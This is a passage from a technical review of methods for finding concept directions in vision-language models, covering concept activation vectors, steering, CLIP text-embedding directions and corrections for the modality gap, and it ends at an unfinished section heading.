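# Locating natural-language concepts in the latent space of trained vision-language models

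## What it means to locate a concept in a trained model

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Each layer represents the input as activation vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The space of activation vectors at one layer is that layer's latent space. The numbers aren't labeled, so a person can't look up how the model represents "striped" or "angry". Locating a concept means starting from a phrase and finding a direction or region in one of the latent spaces that represents the concept. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

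A concept here is any property that a person can name. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods for image networks, lists scenes (rainy), whole objects (person), parts of objects (head), materials (wooden), textures (striped) and colours (green). The concepts of interest are often missing from the network's output. For example, a pedestrian detector may well represent legs internally, even though it only reports pedestrians.

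Schwalbe's review calls this search concept localisation and distinguishes it from concept mining, in which researchers start from the activations and then work out what they mean. One mining method, ACE, cuts images into patches, clusters the patches' activation vectors and treats each cluster as a candidate concept. More recently, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them) on the part of the model Gemma 3 that processes images, then used Gemma 3 itself to describe the learned directions in words. Mining can find patterns nobody would have thought to look for, but it may miss the concept a user has in mind. Localisation returns a vector for any concept the user asks for, even one the model doesn't represent, and much of the work lies in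 determining whether the model represents it.

### Three kinds of model

The latent spaces available to search depend on how the model processes its two inputs, such as a photograph of a zebra and the phrase "a striped animal".

A dual-encoder model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, has one network for images and another for text. SigLIP 2's image encoder divides a photograph 256 pixels square into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, or token. This produces 256 image tokens, while the text encoder handles 64 text tokens, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that each image token is 1,152 numbers wide and that the tokens pass through 27 layers. The encoder then condenses them into a single vector for the whole photograph, called its embedding. The text encoder likewise produces one embedding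 for a phrase. Training on matching pairs (40 billion examples for SigLIP 2) makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar, so a user can compare a photograph with a phrase directly. Image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

An adapter-based model attaches a vision encoder to a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 does this. The encoder, a version of SigLIP, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection gives each of the remaining 256 vectors the width of the language model's input vectors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the results soft tokens. They take places in the sequence as words do,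 but match no entry in the model's vocabulary of 262,000 word pieces.

A tokenizer splits the phrase into word pieces, and a table maps each piece to a vector. These vectors join the image tokens in one sequence. Every layer of the language model computes an update for each token and adds it to the token's current vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the residual stream in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is 2,560 numbers wide and runs through 34 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The product with each row is that entry's score, or logit, as the next piece of text.

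An adapter-based model has two kinds of latent space. The vision encoder's latent spaces contain only image vectors, while the language model's contain both image and word vectors. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses this shared space. It synthesises an image whose vector at a given layer is as close as possible to a word's vector at the same layer, then checks whether a different model recognises the concept in the image.

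A vision encoder can feed a language model at more than one layer. In Qwen3-VL, Qwen (2025) used a small network to merge each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token, but also took features from three depths of the encoder and added them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these extra features cover the same grid with the same number of tokens, but come from different depths of the encoder. A concept direction fitted at the very start of Qwen3-VL's language model therefore describes image tokens before all the encoder's features have been added.

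A unified multimodal model generates both text and image tokens with the same weights. It needs an image tokenizer, which converts pixels into discrete symbols that the model can handle alongside text (*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, 2026). The tokenizer turns the zebra photograph into a series of entries from a fixed codebook. *ReasonUni* (2026) builds on a model of this kind, in which one backbone produces text from an image and an image from text, and a separate decoder turns the image tokens back into pixels. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar model, whose developers added 131,072 image codes to a text vocabulary of the same size. No vision encoder runs when the language model processes a picture. The released version accepts image codes but cannot generate them, because its output vocabulary contains only text.

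Some recent designs fit none of these descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder. A single matrix of 35 million parameters replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder and projects patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model. Anyone looking for the concept "striped" in this model can therefore search only the language model's own latent spaces. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that the language model has 48 layers of width 3,840.

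### Comparing two vectors

All the methods rest on two simple measures. The dot product of vectors a and b multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

It grows with the length of either vector. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

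Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions, d. To compare a fixed direction with a random one, we can rotate the space so that the fixed direction is the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine's mean is zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. That is about 0.029 for SigLIP 2's 1,152 dimensions and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions that *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports for Qwen3-VL-8B.

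A cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions is small, since the angle is 78 degrees and one vector accounts for only 4 per cent of the other's squared length. But it is also nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, so a reader who sees only the 0.2 could underrate or overrate the match. This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but a trained model's activations are not. If they all share a large common component, even two unrelated images will have a high cosine. Centring the activations, by subtracting their mean vector first, removes this component. A stricter test compares the candidate direction with those the same procedure produces from arbitrary examples.

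### Fitting a direction from example images

Before researchers used text to find concept directions, they usually used images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected photographs that show a concept and a second set of random photographs, ran both sets through the network, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. A linear classifier trained on a model's activations is called a linear probe. It computes v · h + b for an activation h, and the points where this sum is zero form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line across a page. The vector v is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the side where the concept is present. Kim and colleagues named it the concept activation vector (CAV).

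Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that such classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy, so the two sets of images seldom separate cleanly. Accuracy is informative only on images not used in training, because in 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane can split any 4,097 points into any two groups, barring accidental alignments. A probe trained on a few dozen photographs of stripes can therefore separate them perfectly from the other training images, but it could separate thirty arbitrary pictures from thirty others just as well.

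The difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, takes less computation than training a classifier. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) worked out when the two methods give the same direction. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method related to the usual probe, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. If the activations spread equally in every direction around each mean, this multiplication does not change the direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that equal spread is a strong assumption, but in their experiments on image classifiers the difference of means performed about as well as the established method and ran 46 times faster on average. Researchers still use both methods on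 vision-language models; *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from probes with vectors from the centres of concept classes such as "red square".

A CAV by itself leaves open whether the concept matters to the network's decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore added a sensitivity test, Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Let z(h) be the network's score for the class "zebra", as a function of the activation h at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

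S = ∇z(h) · v

which measures how fast the score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that nudges every prediction by a hair scores as high as one that decides them. To weed out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refitted the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They kept a result only if a t-test showed that the scores differed reliably from 0.5, the value to expect if the concept had no bearing on the class.

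Faster computation does not reduce the number of example images needed. Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a search engine in some experiments, while Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 per concept, against 60 random images that they redrew 30 times. Covering every combination of ten colours and ten shapes would take a hundred sets. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues call the need for example sets a major limitation of CAVs, because the work grows with every concept of interest. Text-based methods try to avoid this work by using a phrase instead of images. Checking the resulting direction still takes some labelled images, but far fewer people need to collect them for each new concept they want to try.

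### Reading and steering

Once a researcher has a direction v, there are two things to do with it. Reading measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation:

s = v · (h − mean)

Here the mean is the average activation over a broad set of inputs, so an average input scores zero. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures in a similar way, by their cosine similarity with a CAV, which helped them check the CAV as well as the pictures. When they sorted images of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits.

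Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and lets the remaining layers run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A sensible value depends on how long activations are at that layer, so Nicolson and colleagues scale their vectors by the average length. TCAV's derivative is the limiting case as α approaches zero. Steering can also act on part of an image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes a vector by averaging the difference between an object's image tokens when a question refers to that object and when it does not. In one example, the model had to name the objects to the left of a bottle. Subtracting the vector from the correct object's tokens and adding it to a wine glass's tokens changed the answer to the wine glass.

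The same vector can be used for both readout and intervention. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this with directions derived from the model's own vocabulary. A vector that works for one may not work for the other. If v has length 1, the formula guarantees that adding αv raises the reading at that layer by exactly α, whatever v is, so the increase is not evidence about the model. The evidence comes from the output, which changes only if later layers respond to the added vector.

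### Directions and regions

Representing a concept as a single direction assumes that a hyperplane can separate examples with more of the concept from examples with less. This assumption can fail even in a network that classifies perfectly. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tiger and zebra diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can identify each animal. But no straight line separates the striped animals, tiger and zebra, from the plain ones, lion and cow. The difference of means also fails, because both pairs average to the centre of the square and the difference is zero.

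A concept region covers such cases. The simplest kind is a cluster, where an activation belongs to the concept if it lies within some distance of the cluster's centre. Crabbé and van der Schaar allow several clusters. They count a point as part of the region if examples with the concept lie more densely around it than examples without the concept. In practice, they fit a classifier with a curved boundary, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On networks for digits, heartbeats and bird species, this classifier was substantially more accurate on new examples than a linear CAV, especially in the later layers. Across bird species, the correlation between a concept's score for a class and the true share of that class showing the concept was 0.86 with regions and 0.52 with TCAV.

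These networks were fairly small and specialised, so the size of the gain is little evidence of what to expect in a current vision-language model. A region is also harder to use for steering. One can test whether an activation lies inside it, but there is no single vector to add, because the direction into the region depends on the starting point. A curved boundary is also more flexible, and a flexible enough classifier can construct a concept from information that the model holds but never combines in that way itself.

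### What a proposed direction has to show

A direction labelled "striped" is a hypothesis, whatever method produced it. One test is whether the direction responds to the concept in images that were not used to find it. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of a vector labelled "striped" that also encodes "red", which would pass a careless version of this test. A second test is whether the model uses the direction. This requires steering or a sensitivity test, because a probe can pick up information that never reaches the output. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies both tests. It measures the cosine between probes trained for the same concept on different kinds of scene, which should be high if the probes found something general, and separately tests whether the directions alter the models' outputs.

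The remaining test is whether the finding holds at other layers and in other models. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors at two layers consistent only if, for every input, adding the earlier layer's vector and running the network forward gives the same activation at the later layer as adding the later layer's vector there. Equal width does not guarantee consistency, because the layers in between transform the activations. Different models may also have different widths. To compute the cosine similarity between a 1,152-dimensional vector from SigLIP 2 and a 4,096-dimensional vector from Qwen3-VL-8B, researchers must first fit a map from one space to the other.

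## From a phrase to a vector through the text encoder

Dual-encoder models provide the most direct way to turn a phrase into a direction, because the phrase's text embedding can serve as the concept direction. The procedure comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP and used the procedure to classify images given only the class names.

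### The recipe

To find a direction for "striped", a user takes these steps:

1. Put the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of a striped object" and "a close-up photo of a striped texture".
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder. CLIP's encoder splits the sentence into word pieces, adds a marker at each end and takes the top layer's activation at the closing marker. A linear projection then carries this activation into the space shared with images.
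3. Divide each vector by its length, so that every template has equal weight.
4. Average the vectors and divide the average by its own length.
5. Compute the cosine between the result and each image's embedding.

If e₁ to e_K are the scaled vectors for K templates, and x is an image embedding of length 1, the direction and the score are

v = (e₁ + … + e_K) / ‖e₁ + … + e_K‖

s = v · x

The vector v plays the same role as a linear probe's vector, except that it comes from the text encoder and there is no intercept b. To classify an image, one computes a vector for each class name and picks the class with the highest score. With a single concept, there are no other classes to compare, so the scores can only rank images unless some labelled images are available to set a threshold.

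The CLIP paper compared this method with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings, using a few labelled images per class. Averaged over 20 datasets, the method matched classifiers trained on four images per class. One likely reason is that a photograph shows many concepts at once, whereas a phrase names the intended one. Results varied widely by subject. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the method beat a fully trained classifier on features from ResNet-50, an older image network, by 7.7 percentage points. On flower species and aircraft variants it fell more than 10 points short, and it was weak at counting objects and detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. A poor result may be due to the text vector, even if the image embedding contains the concept. Fitting a probe on labelled images can help show whether the text vector or the image embedding is at fault.

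A context concept, such as "in a tree", has to apply to some object, so the encoded sentence must include one. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. One is to encode a general sentence such as "a photo of an object in a tree". The other is to encode a sentence for every class name, such as "a photo of a squirrel in a tree" and "a photo of a kite in a tree", and average the vectors over all the names and templates. Averaging dilutes what is specific to squirrels or kites and keeps what the sentences have in common.

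Moayeri and colleagues tested such vectors on image features they had mapped from other models into CLIP's space. For "red food", American lobster was among the top-ranked classes, and the lowest-scoring lobster photographs showed uncooked lobsters. On a dataset with labelled attributes, the scores reached an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute outranks a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

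Another variant subtracts the embedding of a second phrase. Subtracting the embedding of "a photo of an object" from that of "a photo of a striped object" cancels what the two phrases share, including anything that only reflects that they are photo captions. The second phrase can also be an opposite, as in "an angry face" minus "a calm face". It affects the result as much as the first phrase does, so an image can score high on this vector because it looks angry or merely because it doesn't look calm. An image without a face, such as a picture of a teapot, may get any score.

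### Why contrastive training makes this plausible

CLIP learned from batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs. For an image with embedding x_i and its caption with embedding t_i, the loss is

L_i = −log [ exp(x_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · t_j / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The number τ, called the temperature, ended up at 1/100 in CLIP. At that temperature, a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds of a caption by e⁵, or about 148.

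Training on this loss raises the cosine similarity of each matching image-caption pair above that of the mismatched pairs. If captions that mention stripes usually accompany pictures of striped things, the loss falls when the embeddings of those captions and pictures share a component that other embeddings lack. Each batch resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes, each described by a caption and illustrated by one image. Scoring images against a phrase is therefore close to what the model did in training.

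The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change it, and no particular value marks a match. It never compares images with images or captions with captions, and it doesn't require image and text embeddings to occupy the same region. It applies only to the final embeddings, so a text embedding is not a direction in the latent spaces of the image encoder's inner layers. The text encoder returns a vector for any string, even if nothing in the training images corresponded to it.

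Captions also omit most of what an image shows. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue that this biases the image encoder towards the salient objects that captions tend to name. The encoder has no access to the caption, so the safest way to lower the loss is to encode what captions usually mention. Across the many models they measured, a smaller bias towards objects did not necessarily bring better attribute recognition, so a strong bias does not by itself imply that a model's directions for attributes such as "striped" are poor.

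### How much the wording matters

A bare word is often ambiguous. ImageNet, a dataset of a thousand object classes, uses "crane" for both the bird and the construction machine, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a dog. Single words were also rare as captions in CLIP's training data. The CLIP paper reports that replacing the bare name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Some templates contradict each other, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", so that the average favours neither size. Across 36 datasets, better templates and averaging together raised accuracy by almost 5 points, about the same gain as from using four times the computing power.

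The gain from averaging can be much smaller. *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* (2023) used CLIP's text embeddings to train other image models to handle unfamiliar picture styles. Replacing a single template with the average over 80 templates raised accuracy from 88.5 to 89.0 per cent in one version of the method and from 88.3 to 88.8 per cent in another.

It also helps to say what kind of thing the phrase names. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) lists "a photo of a {label}, a type of texture" for textures and "a photo of a person doing {label}" for actions. For each dataset, it averages one such template with seven general ones, including "a origami {label}" and "a {label} in a video game". A user looking for "striped" could start with the texture template.

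A template that sounds natural to a person may not work best. *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT to propose templates and kept those with high accuracy. One of the best for textures was "The essential elements of {label} are amplified with visual simplicity". Templates found with one CLIP model also kept their performance on CLIP models with other image encoders, which suggests that they did not depend on quirks of a single network.

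Researchers still choose most templates by habit. *ProCAP* (2026) lists two per dataset and leaves a systematic study of template sensitivity to future work. The measurements above are for classification, where a template that shifts all class scores equally does not change the predicted class. With a single concept and a fixed threshold, the same shift would change which images count as striped. It is therefore worth checking how much the image ranking changes between templates before relying on the average.

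### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to describe the modality gap as a general phenomenon. They embedded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP, scaled every embedding to length 1, and computed the mean image embedding m_I and the mean text embedding m_T. The difference

Δ = m_I − m_T

had a length of 0.82. That is large in a space where all vectors have length 1, and plots showed images and texts in two separate clusters. The same pattern appeared in models trained on videos, medical images and protein sequences.

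Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to what they call the cone effect, in which a single encoder's embeddings point in similar directions and so fill only a narrow cone of the space. In CLIP, the average cosine between two image embeddings was 0.47 across the 5,000 photographs, and between two caption embeddings it was 0.51. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The effect doesn't require training, since the average cosine was 0.99 in an image network with random weights. Different random weights also produced different cones, so the embeddings of two encoders are already apart before training.

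Training then fails to bring the image and text embeddings together. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings towards each other by various amounts, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature, the original distance of 0.82 gave the lowest loss, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. A small simulation suggested that mismatched pairs, such as captions that fit another image better, contribute to the gap. They also trained two models from scratch. One started with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30, while the other started with almost no gap (0.04) and ended at 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but a gap can form during training even when there is almost none at the start.

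Later work disagrees about the main cause:

- *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removes the other proposed factors in an idealised simulation and still finds a gap at the end of training. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes calling it the contrastive gap.
- Schrodi and colleagues blame the imbalance of information between images and captions. They trained models on pictures of digits with attributes such as colour and thickness, and varied how many attributes the captions mentioned while keeping the pictures the same.
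- Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that, under idealised assumptions, the lowest possible loss leaves no gap even if each group of embeddings stays in a cone. A gap remains if the images and texts each fill only a flat slice of the space and the two slices differ. It then equals the smallest angle between them.
- *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) studies the embeddings before scaling, where each modality forms an ellipsoid away from the origin. The match between images and texts is best with the ellipsoids off-centre, so the offset may be useful to the model.

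These accounts are partly compatible, since a proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't describe a real training run that stops before reaching it. The experiments all show that a gap can develop even when there was none at the start, which is evidence against the cone effect as a full explanation.

The length of Δ is the usual measure of the gap, but it doesn't account for which image belongs to which text, and it can't distinguish a large gap from widely spread embeddings. Yi and colleagues use the angle between the two mean vectors. Schrodi and colleagues take the average distance between matching images and texts and divide it by a sum that also includes the distances within each modality. They compared 98 models and found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance. Model size explained this pattern better than the gap did, and once they controlled for such factors, a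 larger gap went with worse performance. They also found that two of the embedding's coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly.

### How the gap can reorder images

To see how the gap affects a concept search, write an image embedding as x = m_I + x′ and a text embedding as t = m_T + t′. Here x′ is what distinguishes this image from the average image, and t′ is what distinguishes this phrase from the average text. The dot product expands to

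x · t = m_I · m_T + m_I · t′ + x′ · m_T + x′ · t′

When the text is fixed and the images vary, m_I · m_T and m_I · t′ are the same for every image, so they don't affect the ranking. The product x′ · t′ compares the specific content of the image with that of the phrase, which is what the user wants. But x′ · m_T also affects the ranking, because it measures how closely each image resembles the average text. For a given image, it is the same whether the phrase is "striped" or "angry".

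A small example with three-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. The vectors do not have length 1, to keep the arithmetic simple. Let

m_I = (0.5, 0, 0)

m_T = (−0.5, 0, 0.4)

t′ = (0, 0.3, 0), for the phrase "striped"

x′ = (0, 0.2, −0.2), for a striped image

x′ = (0, 0, 0.2), for a plain image

The second coordinate represents stripes, and only the striped image has any. The products are as follows:

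| | m_I · m_T | m_I · t′ | x′ · m_T | x′ · t′ | x · t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped image | −0.25 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| Plain image | −0.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.17 |

The plain image scores higher than the striped one because its third coordinate happens to agree with the average text. Dividing by the lengths doesn't change the ranking, since the cosines are about −0.66 for the striped image and −0.45 for the plain one. Centring leaves only x′ · t′, which is 0.06 for the striped image and 0 for the plain one, so the striped image then scores higher.

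Centring only the images removes m_I from both, which raises both scores by 0.25, to −0.02 and 0.08, and leaves their order unchanged. Correcting the order requires removing m_T from the text vector. Subtracting a neutral phrase's vector also does this, because both phrases' vectors contain m_T and it cancels in the difference.

When the image is fixed and the phrases vary, as in classification, x′ · m_T is now constant, and m_I · t′ is larger for phrases that resemble the average image. A user who compares one photograph with a list of candidate concepts therefore needs to remove m_I.

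### Subtracting the means or removing directions

The simplest correction subtracts m_I from every image embedding and m_T from every text embedding, then rescales the results to length 1 if the score is a cosine. SpLiCE, a method that describes an image embedding as a combination of words, begins with this step. Computing the means does not require labels, but they should come from suitable data. If every image in the reference set shows a zebra, their mean contains the "striped" component, and subtracting it removes much of what the user is looking for.

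Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, derived a milder correction from the training loss. The loss compares a matching pair with all the mismatched ones, which is too slow to repeat for every query, so they replaced the mismatched images and texts by their means. Comparing an image's own caption with the average caption gives x · (t − m_T), and comparing a caption's own image with the average image gives (x − m_I) · t. Combining the two, and ignoring a constant, leads to the score

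(x − ½m_I) · (t − ½m_T)

They estimated the means from 100 unlabelled examples and tested the score on three models, using two datasets of captioned photographs. The share of searches that returned the right item first rose by 1.1 percentage points on average. But subtracting half the mean only halves the unwanted term. In the worked example, the striped image would score −0.0425 and the plain one −0.0225, so the plain image would still score higher, though by a smaller margin.

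Another approach is to project out directions that separate images from texts. If u is a unit vector along such a direction, each embedding z becomes z − (z · u)u. This removes everything along u, including differences between images. In the worked example, projecting out the direction of m_I − m_T gives 0.060 for the striped image and 0.069 for the plain one, so the order is still wrong. The projection also leaves in place the component of the average text embedding that lies outside that direction.

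Schrodi and colleagues tested a version of this on real models. They set embedding coordinates to zero one after another, starting with those whose means differed most between images and texts, and rescaled the rest. The gap closed, but performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered. They also compared how the two modalities arrange the same classes by ranking the other classes by closeness to each class, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings, and counting the share of pairs whose order differed. With CLIP, the share was 34 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 50 per cent in sets of a hundred classes, the share expected from unrelated rankings. A constant shift cannot correct this mismatch, because it moves all the embeddings of one modality together.

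Liang and colleagues also found no setting that suited every task. Widening CLIP's gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent, while narrowing it raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent.

### When the gap matters for a given task

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) explains much of this disagreement by separating the corrections from the tasks. Using three CLIP and two SigLIP encoders, Sharma and Saxena estimated all means and directions on one half of each dataset, measured the results on the other half, and repeated the split five times. Across 23 encoder-dataset combinations, a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared length of the difference in means.

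The table shows how four corrections changed results on three tasks, compared with the uncorrected embeddings. In classification, the model picks a class name for an image. In standard retrieval, it ranks images against a text query or texts against an image query. In mixed retrieval, it ranks images and texts together in one list.

| Correction | Classification, accuracy in points | Standard retrieval, mean recall | Mixed retrieval, NDCG@10 |
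|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean along the one direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Project out the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Project out the direction, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mean recall is the share of queries with a correct match among the top results, averaged over cutoffs of 1, 5 and 10. NDCG@10 rises from 0 to 1 as relevant items move towards the top of the first ten.

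These corrections improve mixed retrieval because, without one, a text query ranks nearly all texts above all images, and an image query ranks nearly all images above all texts. In a larger set of mixed tests, where the relevant items always belonged to the other modality, the uncorrected NDCG@10 was 0.0002. Projecting out the one direction raised it to 0.216 and subtracting the full means raised it to 0.242, while removing random directions had no effect. Anyone searching a collection of both pictures and captions for "striped" needs a correction of this kind.

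Subtracting the mean along the one direction has a mixed effect on classification. It removes part of m_I · t′, the bias towards certain class names, and this changed 27 per cent of the predictions. Of all the answers, 5.8 per cent went from wrong to right and 7.8 per cent from right to wrong, so the bias was helping slightly more often than it hurt. A term that does not depend on the particular image can still favour the right class by luck, or because some classes are more common.

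In standard retrieval, the rescaling after projection causes much of the drop in recall. Embeddings differ in how much of their length lies along the removed direction, so dividing by the remaining length inflates some candidates' scores more than others. Sharma and Saxena used the geometry of the embeddings to derive a formula that undoes this inflation. It raised mean recall from 0.707 to 0.844, compared with 0.851 for the embeddings before projection.

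Ranking images by a concept phrase most closely resembles standard text-to-image retrieval. In that task, full centring lowered mean recall by 0.014, whereas Zhou and colleagues had gained about a point by subtracting half of each mean without rescaling. The worked example proves that the unwanted term can reverse a ranking, but these results give no reason to expect that it usually does. Both studies also used full captions as queries, which contain much more detail than "striped". With a few dozen labelled images, users can compare the rankings with and without centring for their concept.

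Sharma and Saxena then predicted the effects for a model they had not used before. They got the direction of 10 of the 12 effects right, but ranked all the corrections correctly on only one of the three tasks. Their account therefore predicts whether a correction will help more reliably than it predicts how much the correction will help.

### What remains after subtracting the means

Image and text embeddings can have the same mean and still be distributed differently. After full centring, Sharma and Saxena could still tell images from texts in 21 of their 23 combinations. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the remaining difference in six dual encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a million embeddings from each model, with a small extra reward when a matching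 image and caption activated the same dictionary directions. They then sorted the learned directions into those active for both modalities and those active almost only for one.

Most directions were shared. A few strong single-modality directions behaved like constant offsets and produced most of the gap, while others represented features such as bad image cropping or patterns of names in text. To test the corrections, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how far each caption lay from its tenth-nearest image and compared this with the same distance for images. Shifting the means together left the two sets of distances clearly apart, but removing the single-modality directions made them overlap.

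This removal changed retrieval recall by only 0.021 or less in five of the models, but by 0.125 in the smaller of the two CLIP models. The method also uses the autoencoder's reconstructions, which miss between 12 and 26 per cent of the variance in the original embeddings and could therefore miss some information about a concept.

The leftover difference matters most when a user adds a text vector to an image embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe adding the phrase "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby to find a sapphire. The sum contains components that occur only in text, so it doesn't resemble any real image embedding. On a score of how far such sums differ from real images, the six models ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Keeping only the shared directions of the phrase lowered the scores to between 0.61 and 0.77. Centring can therefore work well enough for ranking images but still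 leave a text vector that is poor for editing them.

### Specialised images

The mean embeddings matter more when all the images look alike. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP and SigLIP with two medical counterparts, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, on four medical and four everyday datasets. They measured how narrow each cone was by R, the length of the mean of the unit-length embeddings. R is near 0 if the embeddings point in all directions and 1 if they are identical.

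For CLIP's image embeddings, R was 0.691 on everyday photographs from COCO-QA and 0.970 on chest X-rays. The average squared distance of such embeddings from their mean is 1 − R², so about 52 per cent of the squared length distinguishes everyday photographs from one another, compared with only 6 per cent for X-rays. Any information CLIP encodes to distinguish X-rays with fluid in the lungs from those without it must be in that 6 per cent. For MedSigLIP, R on the same X-rays was 0.735, so 46 per cent of the squared length distinguishes them.

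Restrepo and colleagues then moved the image and text embeddings towards each other in ten steps, from the original gap to a full shift of the means, and rescaled them each time. At every step they trained a linear classifier on the image and text embeddings together, for tasks such as detecting diabetic eye disease. Closing part of the gap improved results across datasets, but closing it completely sometimes lost a little of the gain, mostly for the medical models on retinal photographs.

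This use of the embeddings differs from comparing a phrase with an image. A linear classifier with an intercept can absorb any constant shift, so the improvement must come from the rescaling or from the way the classifier trains. The figures for R are more directly relevant to concept search. If a user subtracts the mean of everyday photographs from a chest X-ray, most of what remains is common to all chest X-rays, so the reference images should be X-rays too.

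## Describing embeddings with phrases and with learned features

Cosine similarity compares an image with one phrase at a time. A photograph of a zebra on dry grass may score well on "zebra", "striped", "safari" and "wildlife", partly because the text embeddings of these phrases are similar. The score for "striped" then partly reflects how well the image matches the other phrases. Splitting the image embedding into parts and describing each part separately can reduce this problem.

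### Rebuilding an image from phrases

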